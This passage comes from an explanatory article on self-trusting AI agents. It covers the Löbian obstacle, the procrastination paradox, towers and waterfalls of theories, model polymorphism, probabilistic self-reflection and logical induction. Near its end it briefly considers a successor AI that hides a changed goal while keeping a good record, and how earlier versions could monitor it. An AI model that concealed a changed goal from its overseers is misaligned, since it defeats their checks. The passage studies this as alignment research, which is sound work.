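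Halpern and Moses repair the rule by having the sender stay silent only if it believes that the bit would arrive even if it sent nothing in this round. A sender that follows the new rule sends the bit once, and they prove that the bit always gets through. If the sender stays silent because of this belief, it has in fact sent nothing in this round, so the bit will still arrive if the sender correctly predicts its own conduct. If it never forms the belief, it sends in every round. The rule doesn't tell the sender when to send, so a sender that always waits until round 1,000 also follows it. In the same way, an agent with correct beliefs about itself may put off pressing the button for as long as it likes, but not forever.

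### Probabilities don't remove the paradox

Agents that use Christiano's probabilistic logic, which assigns probabilities to statements to avoid the Löbian obstacle, procrastinate in almost the same way as agents that rely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that Fallenstein found this in 2014.

Reflective oracles make it easier to see how this can happen. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they couldn't compute themselves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. A program gives it another program M and a number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability that M outputs 1 is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

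The random answers keep the oracle consistent. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the definition allows random answers at that value.

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to describe games between players who know each other's programs. If each player tries to predict the other by running its program, neither ever finishes. Each player can instead ask a reflective oracle which of its actions has the higher expected utility. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' choices then form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*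 uses these oracles for the same purpose.

For the button, let aᵢ be the probability that the agent presses at step i, given that it hasn't pressed before. Let bᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that it presses at step i or later. A program that computes bᵢ can't run through an endless future. It can only check what happens at step i and otherwise rely on the oracle's probability for the steps after that:

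bᵢ = aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × bᵢ₊₁.

At step i, pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth bᵢ₊₁. If bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, the agent has to press, so aᵢ is 1 and therefore bᵢ is 1. If bᵢ₊₁ is 1, then bᵢ is 1 whatever the agent does. So bᵢ is 1 at every step, and the agent is always indifferent between pressing and waiting. The agent can press with probability 0 at every step, while the oracle assigns probability 1 to the agent pressing eventually. An oracle with which the agent always presses at once also satisfies the definition, but the agent would calculate the same values with either oracle.

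### Deadlines

The paradox requires endless time, which no real machine has. Suppose the button stops working after step 100. At step 100 the agent can't leave the task to a later self, so it presses. It can therefore safely wait at step 99, and at every earlier step. The agent may not press until step 100, but it loses nothing by waiting because it doesn't care when it presses.

The agent can avoid postponing forever without setting a date, as long as its chain of successors is well-founded, meaning that every sequence of handovers has to end. One way to ensure this is to make the agent use a weaker theory each time it waits. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of theories that starts with ZFC, where each later theory adds the claim that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that starts with the seventh extension can justify waiting seven times. It then has only ZFC,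 and the Löbian obstacle stops it from justifying another wait, so it presses the button.

An agent with a finite life has a deadline only if it knows when its last chance will be. A machine that has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step will almost certainly break down eventually, but it never knows that it must press the button now. It has a reason to press only if it considers the risk of breaking down.

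### Discounting and the risk of failure

Suppose pressing n steps from now is worth 0.9ⁿ. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses at once. Pressing at step 1,000 and never pressing look the same for the first 999 steps. Without discounting, their values are 1 and 0, but with discounting they differ by less than 10⁻⁴⁵.

Discounting also makes some proofs about later selves possible. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison between two discounted totals can take the form of a claim about every finite stretch of the future, which a finite computation will refute if it is false. Fallenstein describes an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next one is right about claims of this kind. "The AI never destroys the world" can be such a claim, but "the agent presses the button at some time" can't, because no finite number of steps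 without a press refutes it.

Discounting has the drawback of changing the agent's goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would rather press for 1 now than wait one step for a payoff of 1.1, which is a bad choice if its designers don't care when it presses.

A risk of failure has the same effect on the arithmetic without changing the goal. Suppose each step of waiting carries a probability f that the agent loses its chance to press, perhaps because its hardware fails or someone removes the button. Waiting one step and then pressing is worth 1 − f. If waiting brings no benefit, the agent should press at once for any f above 0.

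If waiting lets the agent learn something that raises the payoff from 1 to 1 + g, it pays to wait one step only if

(1 − f)(1 + g) > 1, or equivalently g > f/(1 − f).

If f is 0.01, a gain of slightly over 1% is enough to justify waiting, but if f is 0.2, the gain has to exceed 25%. For the controller, a night of analysis raised the expected payoff from 2 to 4, so g is 1, and the analysis is worth waiting for as long as f, the chance of losing the opportunity overnight, is below one half.

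If the gains from learning get smaller, the agent can apply the condition again at each step. Suppose the risk of failure f is 0.1 per step and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, then to 1.875. With that risk included, pressing after zero, one, two or three waits is worth 1, 1.35, 1.42 or 1.37, so the agent should wait twice. If the whole gain comes at the end, the agent has to consider all the steps together. A gain of 50% that arrives only after three steps is worth waiting for even though the first step alone brings nothing, because 0.9³ × 1.5 = 1.09, which is more than the 1 from pressing immediately.

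In the paradox, the agent fails mainly because of its own reasoning. Its later self has the same program and the same observation, so if today's self waits, tomorrow's self will wait too. Then f is 1, and no gain is large enough to make waiting worthwhile. An agent that estimates f only from hardware faults will underestimate it.

### A button that pays more the longer one waits

Now suppose the agent gets a reward of t if it presses the button at step t. At every step, it can get 1 more by waiting one more step and then pressing. An agent that decides by this comparison at every step never presses the button and gets nothing.

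With this button, even an agent that knew exactly what it would do at every future step would have no best plan, because pressing at step t is always worse than pressing at step t + 1, and never pressing is worst of all. The problem therefore doesn't come from too much trust. With the original button, pressing at any fixed step is a best plan, and the agent's mistake is to treat never pressing as equally good.

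Even a bounded payoff can leave the agent with no best time to press the button. If the payoff at step t is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, waiting always increases it, but at step 10 the agent can already get more than 0.999 and could reasonably settle for that. If the payoff is t, the agent has to stop at some arbitrary step. It also has to stick to its plan, because an agent that has decided to press at step 100 will find when it gets there that it could get more by waiting another step.

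A risk of failure sometimes restores a best time to press. If f is 0.1, planning to press at step t is worth t × 0.9ᵗ, which is highest at steps 9 and 10, at about 3.5. But if the payoff starts at 1 and grows by 20% per step, each wait multiplies the expected payoff by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so waiting always looks better. A plan to wait 100 steps has an expected payoff of about 2,200, but the agent has about one chance in 38,000 of collecting anything. If it never stops waiting, it will certainly get nothing.

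### What a justified postponement needs

An agent can have a good reason to wait even without a deadline. Suppose that each night the controller has a one-half chance of finishing its analysis, after which its decision is worth 4. Installing without the analysis is worth 2, and each night there is a 0.1 chance of losing the opportunity. If the agent waits until the analysis is finished, the value V of waiting satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × V), so V is about 3.3. Since this is more than 2, the agent should wait, and if the analysis isn't finished in the morning, it should wait again, although its situation hasn't changed. The chance of finishing the analysis each night doesn't depend on a later self deciding to stop waiting. The button agent's wait, however, can end only if the agent makes a decision that it has reason to reject by its own argument.

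The controller can also learn from each night that passes without a result. The button agent doesn't learn this way, because it has a proof that it will press and doesn't treat any number of steps without a press as evidence against that proof. Suppose the controller starts by assigning a 10% probability to the analysis never finishing. After four nights without a result, that probability is 64%, and waiting one more night is still worth the risk. After five nights it is 78%, just above the point at which installing becomes the better choice, so the controller installs the update.

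## Repairs that limit what the agent trusts

The controller that searches overnight for a proof that the update is good can guarantee only −4 from waiting, because it can't prove that its later self's proofs are true. If it is given an axiom that all those proofs are true, it may put a task off forever. Repairs between these extremes give the agent part of that trust. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that, under mild assumptions, a theory that both asserts its own truth and identifies the program that lists its theorems is untrue. A self-modifying agent has to know its own program, so it has to give up some of the trust. The paper also constructs families of true theories that narrowly avoid this combination.

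To see what partial trust is worth, suppose the controller could rely on its later self's proofs. Because the later self installs the update only if it has a proof, the controller would then know that its later self will install only good updates. If the search finds a proof for a good update with probability s, waiting is worth 0.6 × s × 10 = 6s, which is more than the 2 from installing at once if s is above one third.

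### A finite tower of theories

The simplest repair is the tower of theories that Fallenstein and Soares build on ZFC, in which each theory after the first has axioms for trusting the one below. T₀ is ZFC, and for each statement, T₁ adds a trust axiom that the statement is true if T₀ proves it. No theory in the tower has trust axioms for its own proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. All of these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC can't prove it exists. Set theorists usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

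Suppose the controller starts with T₇ and searches for a proof each night:

- Today it uses T₇, which includes trust axioms for T₆. It can therefore approve waiting for a later self that checks proofs in T₆.
- If the first night's search finds nothing, the T₆ self can approve waiting for a T₅ self on the same grounds, and so on down the tower.
- After the sixth night the controller uses T₁. It makes the last permitted rewrite, to a self that uses ZFC.
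- After the seventh night, the ZFC self can still install the update if it has a proof. But it has no trust axioms, so it can't approve another night.

T₇ contains all the lower theories, so today's controller can trust all seven later versions of itself. If each night's search has a one-half chance of finding a proof for a good update, seven free nights are worth 6 × (1 − 0.5⁷), or about 5.95. An endless search would be worth 6, so the limit reduces the value by only about 0.05.

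The limit matters much more when the search is slower. If the nightly chance is 1%, seven nights are worth only 6 × (1 − 0.99⁷), or about 0.41. Letting the last self install the update without a proof would raise this only to 2. The controller gains nothing by waiting, although an endless search would still be worth 6. Waiting would be better than installing at once only with a tower of at least 41 levels.

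A taller tower only delays the problem. Even if the agent starts with a theory that combines all the finite levels, its first successor has to use one particular level, and from there only finitely many waits remain.

Each successor can also prove less than the one before. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones, and always wins eventually, whatever the strategy. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. Adding trust axioms for Peano arithmetic makes the general proof possible. If a tower starts from Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC, an agent that steps down to the lowest level can no longer prove the general result.

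### The waterfall

The chain of trust never ends if the indices increase instead of decreasing, so that T₀ has trust axioms for T₁, T₁ has them for T₂, and so on. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies this definition, even though it looks circular because each theory depends on the next.

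But the theories in that sequence are inconsistent. Raising every theory number in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof. T₀ can prove this, so it can prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. Together with the trust axioms for T₁, this amounts to full trust in T₀'s own proofs. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies the same idea to languages, where each can describe truth in the ones after it, and finds that this brings back the same sequence.

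The waterfall, which *Vingean reflection* credits to Marcello Herreshoff, adds a condition to Tₙ's trust axioms, which apply only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A theory can check this mechanically for any particular n, but it can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent. T₀ therefore can't assume that a proof remains valid when the theories' numbers all go up by one, so the argument for inconsistency fails.

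The agent can now wait as often as it likes and count each night of search at its full value, but it has to hold a false belief, that ZFC is inconsistent. T₀ proves that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n, so it also proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. In effect, T₀ proves that the chain of trust will end at some step, as it does in the finite tower. But if ZFC is consistent, the chain never ends, which is why an agent that uses the waterfall can procrastinate.

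### The consistency waterfall

Fallenstein's consistency waterfall, an infinite sequence of sound theories, keeps the condition but requires less trust. Each theory Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if n is not the code number of a contradiction in ZFC.

An agent that knows the next theory, Tₙ₊₁, is consistent can trust it on claims of the form "for every number k, this check succeeds". If such a claim is false, the check fails for some k, and working through the check for that k gives a proof in Peano arithmetic that it fails. A theory that contains Peano arithmetic and also proves the false claim is therefore inconsistent. So if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and proves the claim, the claim is true.

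The proof that T₀ is consistent starts by supposing that ZFC isn't:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code number of a contradiction.
2. Peano arithmetic can check that n is such a number. The extra axiom of Tₙ therefore has no effect, and Tₙ proves only what Peano arithmetic proves.
3. Tₙ₋₁ then amounts to Peano arithmetic and the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Tₙ₋₂ adds the claim that this theory is consistent too, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
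4. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. It follows that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
5. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by line 4 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

T₀ is therefore consistent if ZFC is, and so are the later theories. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could prove this by checking the contradiction. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent too. All the added axioms are therefore true, so these theories, unlike the waterfall's, never prove anything false.

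An agent can wait any number of times with this sequence, but only to protect or compare things that fit the "for every number" form. Expected utility takes some work to fit, because it adds up an endless series of payoffs. Suppose the utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and step t counts for 0.9ᵗ. Fallenstein and Soares restate the claim that waiting is worth at least as much as the fallback as follows. For all numbers m and n,

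Waiting's discounted utility up to step m, plus the total weight of all steps after m, is at least the fallback's discounted utility up to step n.

The left side includes the maximum utility of 1 for waiting at every step after m, and the right side includes nothing for the fallback after n. A check can therefore fail only if waiting is worse. If it is worse, some check will fail, because the weight of the remaining steps shrinks toward 0. For example, suppose waiting earns 0.5 at every step, for a total of 5, and the fallback earns 0.6, for a total of 6. With m and n equal, the check succeeds up to step 21. At step 22 the left side is about 5.44 and the right side about 5.47, so the check fails and refutes the claim. Each check is a finite calculation if a program can compute the utilities and weights as exact fractions.

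Without the discount, the remaining steps would always count in full, and no finite check could refute a false claim. For the controller whose search has a 1% chance of success each night, a discount factor of 0.9 per night reduces the value of an endless search from 6 to about 0.50, so the controller installs at once. With a factor of 0.999, the search is still worth about 5.45. The designers should therefore discount as little as they can.

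The theories also get weaker along this sequence, since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and one thing more. But logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, a kind of number that can't keep decreasing forever. Fallenstein uses this to show that all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal.

### How much trust an endless chain can carry

Logicians outside AI had asked a similar question. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with showing that there are infinite sequences of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. It adds that Peano arithmetic can't prove, as a single statement, that every theory in such a sequence does this. An agent can therefore approve its next successor at each step without being able to approve the whole line of successors in advance.

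Łełyk and Walsh also look at stronger kinds of trust. A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that some number passes a given check, some number does pass it. "The agent presses the button at some step" is a claim of this kind, and the consistency waterfall doesn't cover it. Yet a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent.

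An agent that uses such a sequence can't procrastinate forever. Suppose it waits only if it finds a proof, within a time limit, that it will press the button later. If it found one at every step, it would never press, and the proofs would be wrong. So at some step it must fail to find a proof in time, and then it presses the button.

A 2-consistent theory is also right whenever it proves that something holds at every step from some point on, for example that a system will eventually stop failing for good. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh found such sequences, but they are too complex for a program to list, so an agent couldn't work out which theory to use next. Visser's sequence, which resembles the waterfall, passes on even more trust, but its theories are consistent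 and not 1-consistent. An agent that wants to trust its successors on such goals and use only theories that are right about them has to accept a limited number of waits.

### Model polymorphism

In all these sequences, the agent has to change its theory whenever it waits. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a repair that lets it keep the same theory. They called it parametric polymorphism, and it was later renamed model polymorphism. The theory gets a new symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. It also gets an axiom for every statement: if κ is above 0 and this theory proves the statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

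The parameter κ falls by one with each handover. If κ is positive and the later self proves that an action is safe for the next κ steps, today's agent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps.

If the underlying theory is true of the whole numbers, the theory with κ is consistent because it is true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the axiom requires nothing, so the theory is true. Everything it proves is then true for κ = 0, which is what the axiom requires for κ = 1. The theory is therefore also true for κ = 1, and the same argument extends to every later number.

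The number of waits has no limit, since κ can be as large as the designers like. The agent also avoids the procrastination paradox. To put off pressing the button, it would have to prove that its later self will press it within κ steps, whatever κ is. This fails when κ is 0, because there are then no later steps, so the agent can't prove it and presses at once.

The value the controller can credit to waiting depends on whether the designers let it assume that κ is positive. If they do, it can credit a night of search with the full 6s, as long as its later self has to prove that the update is good without that assumption. The claim that the update is good doesn't mention κ, so it isn't weakened when κ falls by one. If the controller has to allow for κ = 0, it can't use the axiom to conclude anything about its later self, and it can still guarantee only −4.

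The designers can see that a positive κ is a safe assumption, but the agent can't prove it. It also isn't clear what κ is supposed to mean to the agent.

### Watching a copy and staying switched on

All four repairs avoid the Löbian obstacle in some way, and only the waterfall is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. *Vingean reflection*, which came out of a MIRI workshop, therefore proposes harder tests.

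In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that takes a lot of computation. It sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent can prove that the copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe, so it could save time by taking the same action. If the delay from a night of thinking loses the controller 0.5, adopting the copy's answer would avoid that loss.

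None of the repairs lets an agent adopt an identical copy's answer to the decision they both face now. A waterfall agent that uses Tₙ can adopt the answer of a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, but not that of a copy that also uses Tₙ. A tower agent can rely only on agents lower in the tower. Model polymorphism lets an agent trust a copy's future decisions, but not its current one, because κ decreases only with time.

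A commenter under the post argues that an agent ought to fail this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take a certain action. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that this one is safe and takes it. The prediction comes true, but the predictor could have named any action, and nobody has checked whether the action is safe.

The post's author replied by changing the problem to require that the copy made the decision on its own, or at least that a chain of copies leads back to one that did. This rules out the predictor's trick, but the agent then needs evidence of how the copy decided as well as what it chose. If two controllers each waited to copy the other, neither would examine the update. The commenter thought model polymorphism was on the right track because it makes some version of the agent do the checking.

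The self-shutdown problem arises for agents with a strict safety requirement. Such an agent may be unable to prove that it will stay safe if it keeps running, but it can prove that it will do no harm once it has shut down. It therefore shuts down, even if it would have stayed safe while running.

A waterfall agent can keep running by replacing itself with a slightly changed successor that uses the next theory. But it has to do so every time it examines its own code, because it can't approve continuing to run unchanged. A tower agent can do the same until it reaches the lowest level, and then it shuts down. Model polymorphism passes the test, since the agent can approve a later self with exactly the same program. Yudkowsky objected that it doesn't pass in spirit, because the agent can trust its later self only because that self is later. The agent still needs a modified successor, and the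 passage of time supplies the modification.

| Repair | Permitted waits | Can adopt a copy's answer | Can keep running unchanged | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite tower | A fixed number | No | No | Yes |
| Waterfall | Unlimited | No | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall | Unlimited, for "for every number" claims | No | No | Yes |
| Model polymorphism | Unlimited, if κ is positive | No | Yes | Yes |

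### Trust from outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, argues that agents don't need any of these constructions. A formal logic L consists of rules for handling symbols. Whether its conclusions are true depends on what the symbols stand for in the agent's environment, which L alone can't determine. For example, a chess program that lacks the castling rule can follow all the rules it has and still draw false conclusions about a game. An agent that acts on its reasoning must therefore already believe, outside L, that L is sound. The post argues that this belief applies equally to proofs in L that come from someone else, so the agent can leave the search for proofs to an assistant with more computing power.

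In the comments, a critic objects that this only creates a stronger theory, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons in L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, including itself. The author answers that both agents can hold the extra belief as long as they accept only proofs in L. The critic thinks this restates the obstacle, and asks what the agent would do differently.

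Löb's theorem still matters for the controller, although the author, who accepts the theorem, disputes that it matters. Suppose today's controller believes that L is sound, and its later self will install the update only if it has a proof in L. Waiting one night is then worth 6s, as it would be with a two-level tower. If the search finds nothing, the later self has to decide whether to wait a second night. It can't justify waiting with a proof in L, because it would need to know that proofs in L are true. If it may also act on its belief that L is sound, it acts on L′, which today's controller can't prove sound. The post is right about an assistant that only reports proofs, like the one Weaver describes, because today's agent never has to approve the assistant's later choices.

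The post's more useful suggestion is that the agent should treat its own soundness as a hypothesis. It would start out less than certain, compare its conclusions with what happens, and, when they are wrong, change its logic or its interpretation of the symbols. None of the four repairs lets an agent act on, say, 99% confidence in its proofs, because they all require a proof that its later self can be trusted.

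## Replacing proof with probability and experience

An agent that wants to act on 99% confidence in its later self's proofs needs a way to reason about its own degrees of confidence. MIRI's 2013 *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, presented a logic for this. Tarski's theorem prevents a language from defining its own truth, but Christiano and his coauthors found that a language can contain a symbol for its own "subjective probability" and describe those probabilities almost exactly.

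In this logic, a function P gives every sentence a probability. P is coherent if it comes from assigning weights to models, which are structures in which the axioms hold. P(A) is then the total weight of the models in which A is true, so every theorem gets 1 and every contradiction gets 0. The language has its own symbol for P, written p, so the agent can form claims such as "p(A) is above 0.9", and P gives those claims probabilities too.

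An agent cannot meet the natural requirement of exact self-knowledge, which is that whenever P(A) is r, the agent is certain that p(A) is r. Let G be the sentence "p(G) is below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain that p(G) is below 0.5, which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.5 or more, the agent would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Each case contradicts its own assumption, so no value of P(G) meets the requirement.

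Christiano and his co-authors ask for slightly less. For all fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < p(A) < b) = 1.

The agent knows every open interval around its probability but may not know the exact value. P(G) can now be 0.5. The agent is certain that p(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but no such interval settles whether p(G) is below 0.5. Because that claim is G, the agent gives it a probability of 0.5. Any other value still fails. If P(G) were 0.4, for example, the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 would make the agent certain of G, so P(G) would have to be 1.

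The proof that some P obeys this rule for every sentence at once uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It maps each coherent P to the set of coherent assignments that assign probability 1 to every true open-interval claim about P. The theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set. The proof doesn't give a way to compute this P.

### What happens to Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem needs inner necessitation, the rule that if F proves A, then F proves that it proves A. Stuart Armstrong observed that this step fails for probabilistic agents, where "p(A) is at least 0.99" replaces "F proves A". An agent that meets this threshold can be certain only that p(A) is above 0.99 minus some small amount, which can be as small as one likes but not zero. Löb's argument breaks down because it has to end at the threshold where it started.

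There is also a direct counterexample to a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The agent can refute 0 = 1. If it knows that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, it can also prove that p(0 = 1) is below 0.99. It can therefore prove the conditional "if p(0 = 1) is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because it can refute the premise. The theorem would then require the agent to be able to prove 0 = 1, which it still can't do.

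The proof-checking controller couldn't prove that if its theory proves "installing a faulty update is at least as good as leaving the controller alone", then that sentence is true. A probabilistic controller can prove the corresponding conditional because it can prove that it assigns the sentence a probability below 99%. This removes an objection to trusting a later self, but it doesn't show that the later self deserves trust, and agents that use Christiano's logic can still procrastinate.

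### Certain of its own incoherence

A stranger problem arises with a second sentence, H, defined as "p(H) is below 1". If P(H) were below 1, the open-interval rule would make the agent certain that p(H) is below 1, so P(H) would be 1. P(H) must therefore be 1, which means the agent is certain that p(H) is below 1 and also certain that it is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on for every number below 1.

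A number that meets all these conditions has to fall short of 1 by an infinitely small amount, and only non-standard models of arithmetic contain such numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent P that obeys the rule puts all its weight on non-standard models, so the agent gives no weight to the ordinary whole numbers its designers have in mind.

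A later result shows that the agent also can't believe R, the claim that p is coherent and obeys the open-interval rule.

1. Suppose R is true and p(H) is below 1. By the rule, p gives probability 1 to "p(H) is below 1", which is H. So p(H) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. If R is true, p(H) is therefore 1, and H is false.
3. The agent is certain of H, so it must give R a probability of 0.

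No coherent P that obeys the rule can give R any positive probability. To estimate how well it will choose after waiting, the agent wants to assume that its later self is coherent and knows its own probabilities. If the later self uses the same P, the agent is certain that this assumption is false, even though it is true. Conditionalising can't raise a probability of 0, so observing good behaviour would never change the agent's mind.

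The agent can avoid this result by requiring only that its estimate of its own estimate of a quantity be correct, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. For a suitable class of quantities, an agent can have estimates that meet this weaker demand and be certain that they do. But the demand resembles the averaging form of van Fraassen's principle, which even an anti-expert can satisfy. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead lets some sentences have only a range of probabilities, which may run from 0 to 1. An agent whose decision depended on such a sentence couldn't calculate a single expected utility.

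### Trust as an ordinary estimate

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that an agent doesn't need a special principle for trusting its later self. He imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates every empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we do. A is considering an outcome in which another agent, B, exists. B may be a new design, or A itself after further observations. The value of that outcome is another such quantity, so A's estimate of it won't be predictably too high or too low, and A will give B's existence the right weight.

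The controller was already reasoning this way when it used its record of 45 correct readings out of 50 to value waiting at about 5. Christiano thinks people's trust in themselves has the same basis. They have no axiom of self-trust, and they trust themselves to the extent that they have found themselves trustworthy.

An agent should therefore treat its own judgement much like that of a wise colleague, as evidence that new considerations can overturn. Suppose the controller learns that its later self, which reads nine tests in ten correctly, has judged the update good. This raises the probability that the update is good from 0.6 to about 0.93. The controller then finds a crash log of a kind that faulty updates produce 20 times as often as good ones. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability falls to about 0.40, and the controller should not install the update. An agent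 with the logical reflection principle cannot revise its conclusion in this way, because once it knows that its theory proves the update good, it has to conclude that the update is good.

Christiano handles self-referential sentences in the same way. If he learns that he gives a probability of 49% to "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability", he comes to believe the sentence. His old opinion was evidence, but learning exactly what that opinion was gives him better evidence. This works because he can form a new opinion after learning about the old one. The sentence G is harder because it concerns the agent's probability at the moment of judging.

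He concludes that stable self-improvement is a case of reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts. Developers will probably have to solve that problem anyway to build human-level AI. If they can build human-level AI without solving it, they could leave the work to that AI.

### How much confidence a rewrite needs

One objection is that small risks add up over many rewrites, so an AI in a long line of successors needs far more confidence than ordinary estimates can provide. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned to proofs for this reason. Christiano replies that few rewrites will matter before the original design is obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13. If each rewrite carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of getting through all ten is about 90%. Raising that chance to 99% would require cutting the risk to about 0.1% per rewrite.

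He thinks ordinary engineering can achieve high confidence because the most worrying errors are very specific ones, which must leave the program working almost as intended while changing its goal and giving it a reason to hide the change. Earlier versions can monitor their successors, and developers can use several supervisory systems that are unlikely to fail together. Developers can also combine small changes into larger packages, so they have fewer switches to check. He estimates that waiting for a package worth 30% slows progress by less than 25%.

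A related worry is that a careful AI might correctly refuse to make risky changes while less careful competitors get ahead. Christiano accepts that doing research in advance could save time, but he doubts it would save much, because an AI with human-level reasoning could do the same research when it needed the answer.

All this depends on A being well calibrated about B, which is the point in doubt. A can compare its earlier forecasts with how earlier rewrites turned out, but those rewrites produced agents less capable than B, and a successor that hides a changed goal would also have a good record for a while. The argument therefore depends mainly on Christiano's reply about hidden errors, which is a judgement about software that he doesn't derive from anything more basic.

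Another objection is that designers can't leave standards of reasoning to the machine. If they omit a valid pattern of reasoning, the first AI will regard that pattern as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. Christiano answers that an effective reasoner will provisionally accept whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, whether they are laws of nature or laws of arithmetic. He points out that people have long argued over the rules of logic and have adjusted them to fit the facts. His report on reasoning without logical omniscience develops a similar idea mathematically. It treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so observations can be evidence about abstract mathematical facts.

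This answer works best for rules that the agent can test often. The controller can check its rule for interpreting tests against many results, but it has far fewer chances to check a rule for deciding when to hand control to a much more capable successor. Christiano himself says it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, and how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence.

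### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplies part of the missing account by describing an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. The algorithm treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day n is the algorithm's probability for the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to the list of proved sentences.

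Each trader in this market is a program that computes its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle down, because if the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If no polynomial-time program can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" must approach 10 cents, since a trader could profit from any lasting bias.

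The algorithm finds its prices in three stages:

- A budgeter scales down each trader's purchases so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed amount.
- A trading firm combines all the budgeted traders into one, with weights that shrink fast enough to limit the firm's total loss. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, so could the firm.
- A market maker examines how the firm will respond to every possible set of prices, and picks prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1.

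The market maker can always find suitable prices because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. It raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this process leaves some set of prices unchanged, and at those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation by brute-force search, so a computer can in principle run it, whereas the existence proof for Christiano's logic doesn't provide such an algorithm.

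A version of G also has a price. Let Gₙ be the sentence "the price of Gₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, Gₙ would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above, Gₙ would be false and they would sell. The price therefore comes so close to 50 cents that no fast trader can tell which side it will be on.

A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic also learns to trust Peano arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general. But the controller's overnight search covers only proofs of limited length, and a short calculation refutes the claim that a faulty update is worth installing. A short proof of that claim would therefore give a short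 contradiction. The inductor can learn to assign this a very low probability, whereas the proof-checking controller couldn't rule it out at all.

### The self-trust theorem

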